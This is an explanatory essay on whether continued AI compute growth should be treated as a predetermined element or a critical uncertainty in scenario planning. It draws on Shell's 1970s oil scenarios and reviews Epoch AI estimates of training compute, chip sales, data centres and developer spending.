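# Is continued AI compute growth a predetermined element or a critical uncertainty in scenario planning?

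## How scenario sets are built and why AI compute appears in them

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write a scenario set, a small group of contrasting, internally consistent accounts of the future, and test their plans against each one. Suppose a government planner is drafting four scenarios about advanced AI in 2030. All four need an assumption about compute, the processing power that companies use to build and run AI systems. Because compute has been growing for years, the planner could assume that it keeps growing in all four scenarios and vary other factors, such as jobs or relations between the United States and China. That would treat compute growth as a predetermined element, a development so firmly under way that it belongs in every scenario. Or the planner could have compute grow in two scenarios and stall in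 the other two, which would treat its growth as a critical uncertainty, a factor that matters greatly and could still go either way.

### Scenarios and forecasts

Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, trace scenario planning to the French government, the RAND Corporation and the US military in the 1950s. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell brought it into business in the 1970s, after its planners came to distrust forecasts. Wack, who had led that work at Shell, argued in *Scenarios* (1985) that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually about right. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will look much like today, and this works until the world changes, which is when managers most need the warning. In the summer of 1981, the median prediction of five prominent forecasters was that US output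 would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it fell by 1.8%.

*The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a methods guide from the UK Government Office for Science, objects to forecast ranges because the high, medium and low versions all come from one fixed model of how the system works, and that model becomes less reliable the further ahead it reaches. A planner who extrapolates past compute growth and adds a band on either side has made a forecast with error bars rather than a set of scenarios. A scenario in which compute growth stalls needs a cause, such as a conflict that cuts off the supply of chips or a collapse in investment, and an account of what else changes.

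Forecasts and scenarios are also used differently. Someone with a forecast plans for the number in it. Schwartz and Ogilvy (1998), in *Plotting Your Scenarios*, compare scenarios to hypotheses that planners write to bring out the risks and opportunities in a particular decision. A department takes a draft policy, imagines carrying it out in each of the four scenarios, and looks for where it would fail. GO-Science calls this policy stress-testing, or wind tunnelling, and it doesn't require anyone to believe that any one of the scenarios will come true.

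An AI scenario set that ends in 2030 has a short horizon by the usual standards. The same guide recommends looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. But *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a handbook from the consultancy Global Business Network, advises a shorter horizon where technology moves fast, and AI has moved faster than most technologies.

### From a long list to a few stories

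Scearce and Fulton start with a focal question tied to a date. In one of their cases, a Californian community college asked whether it should shrink over the next ten years to become stronger. The question comes first because planners can only judge a factor's importance relative to that question. An electricity grid operator and an exam board might both commission scenarios about AI in 2030, but compute growth would matter far more directly to the grid operator.

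The next step is to list the driving forces, which are the changes outside the organisation that could affect the answer. GO-Science asks workshop participants to give each force a direction, as in "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". By that rule, "compute" is too vague. "Continued growth in AI compute" is better, but it still doesn't specify which quantity is growing.

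The planners then place every force on two scales, one for its importance to the question and one for how certain its outcome is. GO-Science attaches a different instruction to each corner of the resulting chart:

| | Outcome fairly certain | Outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **More important** | Prioritise and act | Use in scenarios |
| **Less important** | Park | Track |

For most questions about advanced AI, compute growth seems to belong somewhere in the top row. The argument is mostly about the column.

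Forces in the top left go into every story. According to a summary of Schwartz's method on Mind Tools, a management-training site, scenarios cannot differ over predetermined elements because these are bound to be the same in all of them. Forces in the top right are the critical uncertainties, and planners pick the two or three that matter most and are least settled. They turn each one into an axis between two extreme but plausible outcomes. Crossing two axes makes four corners, and each corner becomes a story. In a study of how Britain might reach net zero emissions, GO-Science crossed an axis for economic growth and technical progress with one for social cohesion and trust in institutions. It gave the resulting scenarios names such as Slow Lane Society and Atomised Society.

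GO-Science also tells planners to choose axes that are independent of each other. Compute growth and AI capability would make a poor pair, because if more compute tends to produce more capable models, two of the four scenarios (plenty of compute with weak models, and little compute with very strong ones) become hard to write convincingly.

*The Current state of scenario development (2007)* describes the two-by-two matrix as the default for all scenario work at many organisations. GO-Science's team used a different method for the first version of *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), starting with five critical uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, which left 13, and had experts vote for the five most varied and informative. Scearce and Fulton describe a simpler method, in which an organisation starts from the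 "official future" it is already planning for and asks how it could be wrong.

Whichever route they take, planners should expect to revisit which elements they treat as predetermined and which as uncertain. Scearce and Fulton's last step is to watch for early signs that one of the scenarios is unfolding, since an uncertainty can be resolved while the scenarios are still in use.

### What the sorting decides

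A planner who writes growing compute into all four scenarios cannot use them to explore what happens if it stops growing. In Wack's account of Shell's exploratory scenarios from the early 1970s, for example, all four had the oil-producing governments raising their tax take at a renegotiation due in 1975. The scenarios differed in the size of the rise (one tripled the take), so managers could compare sizes but not dates. The oil crisis came in 1973, and Shell's planners had prepared the company for such a crisis but not for its timing.

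A mistake in the scenarios can spread to the plans. Scearce and Fulton class a strategy as very low risk if it rests only on implications that hold in every scenario. That is sensible as long as the scenarios don't share a mistake. If all four include plentiful compute, a plan that depends on it will look safe in all of them.

People may also have motives for not questioning an assumption. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center. A planning team there wrote scenarios that included the growth of commercial and foreign space programmes. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic and preferred to assume that their own dominance would last. At a retreat in 2006, they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which reinforced the traditional assumptions.

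A scenario set has room to vary only a few of the things that are in doubt. GO-Science suggests collecting at least ten critical uncertainties before choosing the two axes. If compute growth is one axis, only one other uncertainty can be the second, such as whether AI systems stay under human control, how many jobs they replace, or how many companies own the best ones. Some of the rest can still vary within the stories, but the set is not built around them. Adding axes does not help much, because each one doubles the number of stories. Three axes give eight, and Schwartz and Ogilvy want three or four.

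Another risk of using compute as an axis is that "high compute" and "low compute" scenarios could easily do no more than put numbers on an obvious uncertainty, unless the writers explain what drives compute up or holds it down. Wack complained that most scenarios were of this kind, such as oil at $20 or $40 a barrel, and that managers could do nothing with them.

Planners can also make a baseline assumption, which means holding something constant without believing that it is settled. GO-Science's AI scenarios leave out any new intervention by the British government, although nobody expects it to do nothing until 2030, because departments can test policies more easily against scenarios that do not already contain one. A planner could treat compute growth in the same way and vary other things. Readers cannot tell from the constant alone whether the writers believed it or adopted it for convenience,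 so the writers need to say which, and often they do not. One of the studies that Chermack and colleagues summarise examined the climate scenarios of 24 large Australian companies and found that most gave little detail about their underlying assumptions.

### What compute is

In its AI scenario set, GO-Science considers compute under capability, which covers how quickly AI will improve and whether a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms will hold it back. Answering those questions requires defining "compute", because the word can mean the work done, the machines that do it or, loosely, the money that pays for them.

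The machines are AI chips, processors that do enormous numbers of simple calculations at once. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that supply power and cooling. Developers use the chips for research, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until they fit a very large body of examples. Inference is running the finished model, which happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question.

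Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Inference compute is the computation used to run it afterwards, which accumulates for as long as people use the model.

Developers do not always publish their training compute, but outsiders can often work it out. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a methods page from a research group that tracks AI, gives two ways of doing so. One starts from the hardware. The developers of ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, reported using about 2,500 "V100-days", or the work of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips for one day. Each chip can do at most 125 trillion operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum because of delays in memory and networks, so Epoch AI assumes 30% of it. Multiplying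 all this together gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The other method starts from the model itself, and for most language models it comes down to a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes through the data

For language models, the examples are tokens, or fragments of words. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained once on 10 trillion tokens, would therefore need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For comparison, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025).

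FLOP measure computing work done. The compute stock measures capacity, as the total computing power of the AI chips installed at a company, or worldwide, at a given time. Since chips vary a great deal, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures can overstate working capacity, because chips can perform below their specifications and some of those in the sales figures are not yet installed in a data centre.

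The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers the compute available to the leading developers, and two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Google owns a lot of compute, but much of it is unavailable to its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other purposes. Doubling Google's compute in a scenario could therefore have little effect on Google's next model.

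Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI companies are mostly chips, data centres and power supply. It is only a rough guide to compute. Chip prices don't include the cost of the servers, networks and buildings around the chips, and a data centre typically draws about twice the combined rated power of its chips. Companies also spend the money before they can use the compute, because they still have to build and connect what they have paid for.

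More compute has gone with more capable models largely because a model with more parameters can capture finer patterns, and a model trained on more examples has more to learn from. By the rule of thumb above, raising either one raises the FLOP count. The relationship is regular enough that researchers have fitted "scaling laws" to it, which can predict scores on standard tests from compute within one family of models. Predictions across families are rougher because developers use different data and methods. Erben and colleagues add that better algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute, and that the link between capability and compute used in the main phase of training has weakened as developers find gains elsewhere, for instance by letting a model reason for longer before it answers. They still consider training compute the best available proxy, before a model's release, for what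 it might be able to do. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when there is no model to test.

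## What makes a development predetermined

The idea of a predetermined element comes from Shell's planners in the early 1970s. Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, recalls learning the term, and a plainer phrase for it, "in the pipeline", on joining Shell as chief economist in 1974. Later writers quote Wack's definition of predetermined elements as events that have already occurred, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded.

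Wack illustrates a predetermined development with a monsoon. If very heavy rain falls on the upper basin of the Ganges, the river will flood within two days at Rishikesh, in the foothills of the Himalayas, then at Allahabad three or four days later, and at Benares two days after that. People can know this in advance because the rain has already fallen. McKinsey's article *The use and abuse of scenarios* credits Shell with a shorter version: "It has rained in the mountains, so it will flood in the plains."

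The river is an unusually clear example because the water can only go one way, takes a known time to get there, and in Wack's telling nobody upstream can hold it back. The example would not work if there were a large dam above Rishikesh. The words "or almost certainly will" make the definition much broader, because it then includes events that have not happened yet if the planner is confident enough about them.

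Wack cautioned that although some elements are always predetermined, there are seldom enough of them to support a single forecast. He also warned that errors in studies of the future usually come from poor observation rather than poor reasoning.

### The Shell case

Until the early 1970s, Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), a critical history of the company's scenarios, reports that the forecasts of the time predicted steady expansion. Managers had good reason to believe them, because before 1973 oil had grown more steadily than any other major industry, and demand for it had always grown faster than the economy. A company that built a refinery too early only had to wait a year or two for normal growth to fill it.

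Wack's team asked where the oil would come from. In the United States, oil production had peaked, and gas production levelled off in 1972 because regulators held gas prices down. Companies were not developing coal because forecasters expected nuclear power to take over, but too few nuclear plants were working. Even a 3% or 4% rise in American energy demand would therefore mean a very large rise in oil imports. Japan's economy was growing by 11% or 12% a year and its oil demand by about 20%.

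The team then asked what the government of each exporting country would want. Iran's reserves would grow for about five years and then shrink, so it would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil, but the oil companies' plans implied that it would pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would earn it far more than it could usefully spend. No exporter had both ample reserves and ample use for the money, so none had a reason to produce as much as the importers were going to need.

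In September 1972, the planners presented six scenarios in two families. In one family, the supply of oil was disrupted in 1975, the year of the planned renegotiation with the exporters. These scenarios differed in whether private companies, governments or nobody dealt with the problem. In the other family, there was enough oil. The planners wrote these scenarios mainly to show managers how much they would have to believe to expect that outcome. One of them, the "three-miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil province at once, and Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance. If there were four provinces and their chances were independent, the chance of large discoveries in all four would be 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. The other two miracles were that exporters would willingly use up their reserves and that nothing would go wrong while there was no spare capacity.

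By 1973, the planners had dropped the optimistic family of scenarios and regarded the disruption as predetermined. They were sure that prices would rise rapidly during the 1970s and that exporters would hold back production for political reasons. They did not claim to know when this would happen, how high prices would go or how governments and companies would react. They could think of only two developments that would delay it, and they ruled out both: a discovery as big as the Middle East's in a country that could spend the proceeds, or importing countries seizing the exporting ones. They still wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret having prepared for it.

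The embargo came in October 1973 and oil prices quadrupled, as Turnbull (2022) recounts from company and government archives in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*. Shell's planners had misjudged both the size and the date of the rise. According to Jefferson, the highest price in their January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel. Jefferson, who had not yet joined Shell, had told its chairman that he guessed $10 to $12.

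Steady growth had looked like the most reliable fact about the oil business, but it depended on exporters who had no reason to keep it going, and it did not last. Shell's planners had told the company's refiners, shippers and marketers that they were about to become a low-growth industry, because oil consumption in the industrial countries would now grow more slowly than the economy.

Wack wrote this account twelve years after the event, and it describes a success in which he played a leading part. Some documents from the time were written with less confidence. Jefferson reports that a Shell paper of May 1973 put forward a single crisis scenario and conceded that it was "an extreme assumption", a description that does not fit well with seeing the crisis as inevitable. Turnbull cites the historian Bretton Fosbrook, who doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's strategy at all, but Turnbull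 concludes from Wack's papers that they did have an influence. Wack himself estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios after the 1972 presentations.

Other oil companies were also warning governments about shortages, and Andersson describes a 1967 study in which BP expected the exporters to restrict supply. This makes Shell's foresight somewhat less impressive, but it supports calling the disruption predetermined, because if the causes were already in place, other people should have been able to see them.

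The weakest step in Shell's reasoning was the assumption that importing governments would act only after the crisis had begun. Those governments could have reduced the harm by cutting oil consumption early, and Shell's planners were touring their capitals in October 1973 to recommend this. The assumption proved correct, but it depended on what people would choose to do, which is harder to predict than the course of a river.

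### From events to structures

In the monsoon example, the cause is a single event. Shell instead pointed to relationships between exporters with more money than they could use and importers with no other fuel. In *Pre-determined elements in the business environment*, Burt and Wright (2006) used a scenario case study to develop Wack's idea in this direction. In their account, underlying structures create the predetermined elements, and planners who understand how the factors and actors in those structures affect one another can work out which developments are inevitable and which are fundamentally uncertain. Their summary of Wack's definition is stricter than the original because it doesn't mention events that almost certainly will occur.

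*The Critical Role of History in Scenario Thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) recommends "iceberg analysis" for finding the structure behind events. Events are the part above the water. Trends and recurring patterns are below them, then the structures that produce those patterns, and finally the beliefs that keep the structures in place. In the oil case, a new price demand from Iran would be an event, and rising imports would be a trend. The structure was the mismatch between what importers needed and what exporters had reason to sell. The companies' underlying belief was that exporters would go on producing whatever their customers wanted.

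Many planning teams never examine what causes a trend. Bradfield and colleagues complain that published accounts of scenario planning contain little about separating the predetermined from the uncertain, so teams brainstorm a list of forces and sort them by intuition. They want teams to study the turning points in a system's history, especially those that surprised people at the time.

They also object to the category as planners commonly use it. The predetermined elements in a typical exercise are the parts of the past that the team expects to stay the same, whereas history is largely a record of what did not. Shell's disruption escapes this objection, because it was a predetermined break with the past. Some of the standard examples do not escape so easily. Bradfield and colleagues list four sources of predetermined elements from a 1991 book by Schwartz:

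- **Slow-changing phenomena**, such as population and infrastructure.
- **Constrained situations**, such as Japan's need for a trade surplus, given its large population and few natural resources.
- **Developments in the pipeline**, such as the number of American teenagers in the 1990s, all of whom had already been born.
- **Inevitable conclusions**, such as political gridlock in a United States whose voters refuse both higher taxes and fewer public benefits.

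The teenagers are as safe as the monsoon. The gridlock lasts only until enough voters change their minds.

Identifying what is predetermined also changes what planners are uncertain about. Chermack and Coons studied Wack's private papers and found that identifying the predetermined elements uncovers the true uncertainties, according to a summary on Futurescreening (2015), a website on futures work. At Shell, the obvious uncertainty had been whether oil would become scarce. Once the planners considered that settled, they could work on questions that managers could act on. They simulated an oil shock before, during and after an ordinary economic downturn, and found that Shell should prepare for a much more serious decline than it would otherwise have expected. They also worked out how a government that relied on markets, as they expected West Germany's to do, would respond differently from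 a more interventionist one, such as France's.

Wack's team also found that some apparent uncertainties disappeared on inspection, because many of the outcomes they had imagined were impossible.

### Trends, likely outcomes and baseline assumptions

A long trend may continue because of something that has already happened, in which case that earlier event is the predetermined element, or only as long as people keep making the same decisions. Past measurements look the same in both cases, and people often call a trend predetermined when they mean that it has lasted a long time. Oil demand before the 1973 crisis was a long, smooth trend that depended on people continuing to make the same decisions. Some forecasters went on extending it even after the crisis. Wack shows a well-respected oil company's 1978 forecast, in which the range for demand was far from the actual figure in 1984.

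A highly probable outcome is harder to tell apart from a predetermined one, because Wack's "almost certainly" includes some highly probable outcomes. It helps to ask what the confidence is based on. Little can go wrong if it is based on events that have already happened, but if it depends on several future events, the uncertainty adds up faster than people tend to expect. For example, if an outcome needs five independent conditions, each 90% likely, the chance of getting all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

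Even the outcome planners consider most likely can deserve a scenario in which it doesn't happen, particularly if the consequences would be serious. McKinsey makes the same point by defining risk as probability multiplied by magnitude. In January 1976, Shell's planners expected nuclear plants to approach 50% of electricity generation by 1990, but they also wrote a "nuclear disappointment" case, in which demand for oil and especially coal was considerably higher. Two years later, Shell withdrew its support for nuclear power because of the long lead times.

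A baseline assumption, such as GO-Science's exclusion of new government interventions, is not a claim about the world. One way to identify which kind of constant a scenario set contains is to ask its writers what they would say if it turned out to be false. They would have to admit a mistake if they had called it predetermined, but if they had adopted it as a baseline, they could reply that the scenarios never covered that case and the reader would need different ones.

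### Four tests

The following tests combine points from Wack, Burt and Wright, and McKinsey. The list is not standard, and another reader of the same literature might draw up a different one.

1. Has the cause already happened?
2. Is there a known mechanism from the cause to the effect?
3. Does the effect arrive within the horizon?
4. Could any actor stop it in time?

The test of cause comes from Wack's definition, in the stricter form that Burt and Wright use. The test of mechanism comes from their work on structures. The horizon matters because knowing that a flood will reach Benares next week doesn't help someone planning for tomorrow. The last test generalises what Shell's planners did when they listed the two developments that could delay the crisis and asked whether either was realistic. A development belongs in every scenario only if it passes all four tests.

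Three familiar examples, with a horizon of 2030, give quite different results:

| | School leavers in 2030 | The US presidential election of 2028 | A share price that has risen for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause already happened?** | Yes, they have been born | For the date, yes; for the result, no | No, a further rise needs future buyers |
| **Known mechanism?** | Yes, children grow up | Yes, election law | None from past prices to future ones |
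| **Within the horizon?** | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| **Could anyone stop it?** | Only at the margin, unless the leaving age changes | The vote, hardly; either candidate's victory, yes | Yes, large shareholders can sell |

The school leavers come closest to Wack's monsoon. In a country where people leave school at 18, those who will leave in 2030 are about 14 now. A few will die, and some families will move in or out, but a planner can estimate both. The exception is a change in the law. If the government raised the leaving age to 19 in 2030, there would be hardly any school leavers that year, although the number of 18-year-olds would not change. The number of school leavers is therefore very nearly predetermined, but a careful planner would use the number of 18-year-olds, which is fully predetermined. The horizon also matters, because the children who will start school at five in 2035 have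 not been born yet.

The election's date and its winner have to be treated separately. The law fixes the date, and no ordinary politician can move it, so it belongs in every scenario. The winner depends on votes that nobody has cast yet, so the result is a critical uncertainty if it matters to the question. In Britain even the date is partly open, because the law sets only a latest date and the prime minister can call an election sooner.

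Shell's planners had a similar problem when the oil exporters acted before the renegotiation. A scheduled date is good evidence that something will happen by then, but weaker evidence that nothing will happen sooner.

The share price is not predetermined, even though it has the longest upward trend of the three. It already reflects past profits and purchases, so any further rise has to come from something new. If a known mechanism guaranteed a higher price next year, investors would buy now and the price would rise today. The company might have a factory due to open next spring, which could be a predetermined element, but that would not determine what investors will pay for the shares once it opens.

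### When the end of growth is predetermined

McKinsey sorts predetermined outcomes into four kinds: demographic trends, scheduled events, economic action and reaction, and the reversal of unsustainable trends. The first two fit the tests well. The article's example of a scheduled event comes from American mortgages sold in 2005 and 2006 with low introductory rates for three years. By the time the last of them was sold, anyone who read the contracts could have known that borrowers' payments would jump from 2008 onwards, because the borrowers had already signed and the terms set how and when the rates would rise.

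Economic action and reaction is less reliable than it sounds. In McKinsey's version, higher demand raises prices, which limits demand and brings in more supply. Wack's team expected nearly the opposite from the oil exporters. These countries already had more revenue than they could spend, so a higher price would give them a reason to produce less, at least for a number of years. Both arguments are economically respectable, and a planner can't tell from a general law of supply and demand which one fits the particular suppliers.

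Predetermined developments also include the reversal of unsustainable trends. McKinsey writes that "trees don't grow to the sky" and that business plans often extend trends that plainly cannot last. The article suggests projecting a trend at least 25 years ahead and asking how long it could really be sustained. It warns especially against claims that a new technology has changed the rules, because investors drove railways and radio into bubbles even though both technologies mattered. By this reasoning, very fast growth is evidence that a break is coming. One planner could therefore include continued compute growth in every scenario as predetermined, and another could do the same with the end of that growth.

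They could both be right, if growth continues up to the horizon and ends afterwards. The dispute is about the date, and for growth towards a fixed ceiling some arithmetic helps:

years until the ceiling = log(ceiling ÷ present level) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If an industry's spending starts at 1% of national income and can never exceed 100%, a share that doubles every year will hit the ceiling in less than seven years, while one that grows by 10% a year will take about 48. Neither trend can last forever, but only the first must break within a decade. The ceiling gives only the latest possible date, since an industry would run short of money, workers or customers long before it absorbed the whole economy. A 25-year projection can therefore show that a trend is unsustainable, but it is a poor way to find out whether the trend will break by 2030.

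McKinsey more or less concedes this. Its article gives the example of financial services, which cannot keep growing as a share of the economy, although nobody knows at what share they will stop. McKinsey advises including at least one scenario in which they stop sooner rather than later. The scenarios therefore differ on the timing, even though the eventual end is certain. Shell's planners, by contrast, had a reason to place the disruption within the decade, because they expected most exporting countries to reach the technical limits of their capacity by 1976. They could therefore include it in all their main scenarios.

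### What compute would have to pass

To call the growth of AI compute predetermined up to 2030, a planner would first have to name the quantity, such as the compute stock or the training compute of the largest model. The cause of its growth would also have to have happened already. Data centres under construction and binding orders for chips might qualify, but a company's hope of spending more in 2029 would not, nor would the fact that spending has risen every year so far.

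A known mechanism would also have to connect those commitments to the quantity in the scenario. It would have to cover each step, from paying for chips to making them, powering them and giving a developer access to them. If the scenario is about training compute, the mechanism also has to include the developer's decision to use the chips for training.

How far ahead existing commitments can determine compute growth depends on the lead time, the period between the decision to build capacity and its use in a deployed model. If the lead time were two years, commitments made by the end of 2026 would account for capacity that comes into use through 2028, and growth in 2029 and 2030 would depend on later decisions. If it were four years, existing commitments could cover growth through 2030, provided they were large enough.

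Finally, the planner would have to show that no investor, supplier, government or AI company could cancel, delay or divert enough of the capacity to change the result, not just that they would prefer not to.

Scenario planners have to assess separately whether the direction of AI compute (whether it rises at all) and its growth rate (the factor by which it multiplies each year) are predetermined. Existing commitments might guarantee more compute in 2030 than in 2026 without settling whether it grows by a factor of 1.5 or 4 a year. Over four years, the first rate would give about 5 times as much compute and the second 256 times as much.

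## What is growing, and how fast

People who talk about the growth of AI compute may mean the size of the largest training runs, the chips that the industry buys each quarter, the compute stock, the largest single data centre, or what a leading developer spends on compute. All five have been rising quickly but at different rates, and a planner who applies the rate of one to another can be badly wrong by 2030. Epoch AI publishes estimates for each:

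| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | Uncertainty | Recent level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 times | Since 2020 | 4 to 6 times (90% interval) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known run |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 | Some signs of a further slowdown, not statistically significant | About 13 million H100-equivalents in the whole of 2025 |
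| Compute stock | 3 times, then 2.6 times | 2025, then the latest year measured | 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 | About 20 million sold by the end of 2025 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3 times | Since August 2024 | 2.3 to 5.1 times (simulated) | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| Compute spending by leading developers | 4 times (Anthropic), 3 times (OpenAI) | Published November 2026 | Covers only two companies | Nearly $10 billion a quarter (Anthropic) |

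Some sources give doubling times instead. The conversion is:

yearly growth factor = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Doubling every seven months therefore means growing about 3.3 times a year, and doubling every nine months about 2.5 times.

### The five trends

Training runs have grown fastest. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the five largest language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. If the trend has held since then, some company has now trained a model with about ten times as much compute. Outsiders cannot confirm this because they have little data on closed models after early 2025.

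The combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown half as fast. Epoch AI thinks the signs of a further slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Quarterly figures also vary a lot. The computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

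The compute stock is the running total of those sales, less the chips that owners have retired or not yet installed. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were in operation if chips take three months to install, and 12 million if they take six. If sales grow by a steady factor each year, the stock eventually grows by the same factor. If sales stay level, the stock still rises by the same amount each year, but by a shrinking percentage.

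The growth rate also depends on the unit. Measured in H100-equivalents, capacity grew 2.6 times in the latest year, but it grew 4.6 times by Epoch AI's measure of how much work the chips can do when running AI agents.

In September 2024, the largest AI data centre was xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, with a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The largest is now the nearby Colossus 2, with 1.5 million. In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that no site would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the record capacity to return to trend around the start of 2028, when Meta's Hyperion site is due to reach 3.7 million. The trend line reaches about 5 million by then, so the recovery would be only partial. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more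 calculations per watt.

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Compute grows faster than spending because chip performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The two companies can grow faster than the industry for now because they used only 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

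Epoch AI finds that the cost of individual training runs has also been rising more slowly than their compute, at 3.5 times a year against 5 times. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had risen 2.4 times a year over the longer period since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

### What Epoch AI can and cannot see

Companies seldom publish these quantities directly, so Epoch AI infers them. It estimates how many chips Nvidia has sold from the company's quarterly AI chip revenue, chip prices, and announcements about which chips were shipping. It can then compare the estimate with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

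The evidence for other chipmakers is weaker. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes all the sales figures as estimates, often with significant uncertainty. For Huawei, Epoch AI has no revenue model and calls its ranges "relatively unprincipled". It also makes no allowance for chips that wear out. This omission hardly matters while sales are growing fast, but it would matter if growth stopped.

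Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power capacity from satellite images, permits and company statements, then converts it into computing capacity using the efficiency of the chips the owner has probably installed. For the record-holding sites, it expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 for capacity and three months for timing about 80% of the time. The trend is based on only ten records. When Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that varied the data by plausible errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Epoch AI could also have missed a large site outside the United States. Even a correct figure for the largest data centre does not give the size of the largest training run, because the owner may divide one site among several jobs or link several sites for one job.

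OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI has to guess how Google divides its chips between Google DeepMind and everything else, and its 90% range for DeepMind's computing capacity at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

Estimates for individual training runs can be further off. Epoch AI considers its most confident estimates accurate within a factor of 3, and its most speculative within a factor of 30. When compute grows 5 times a year, a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and a factor of 30 equals more than two years. These errors largely cancel out over a decade and hundreds of models, provided they aren't all in the same direction, but they make it very hard to tell whether the growth rate changed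 last year.

Nearly all of these figures come from Epoch AI or from papers its staff co-wrote, so agreement between two of them suggests the arithmetic is right but isn't independent confirmation.

### Where the growth of training compute comes from

Training compute can grow through increases in the number of chips, the speed of each chip or the length of the training run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these for the ten largest models at any time since 2018. These three quantities multiply together to give training compute, so each one's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

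| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | About 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37 to 1.71 | About 33% |
| Performance per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36 to 1.48 | About 27% |

These three rates multiply to 3.6 times a year, but training compute measured directly grew 4.2 times a year over the same period. The two figures differ mainly because Epoch AI knows the number of chips for some models and the length of the training run for others, so each rate comes from a slightly different group of models. Among the models with all three figures, the product grows 4.3 times a year, close to the direct measurement. Developers may also have kept their chips slightly busier each year, but Epoch AI has estimates of this for only 22 models and leaves it out of the calculation.

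*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year from 2019 to early 2025, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Training compute has grown much faster, but it also depends on how long each run lasts. The performance of the leading company-owned systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year. If developers also train for 1.53 times as long each year, the compute in a run grows by a factor of 2.7 × 1.53 = 4.1 a year, almost exactly the measured trend.

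The two sources differ more on performance per chip. Pilz and colleagues studied the world's fastest systems, whose owners buy the best chips available. The average new chip improved by a factor of only 1.38 a year at 16-bit precision. Epoch AI's estimate rises from 1.4 to 1.6 if the trend starts in 2017 instead of 2018.

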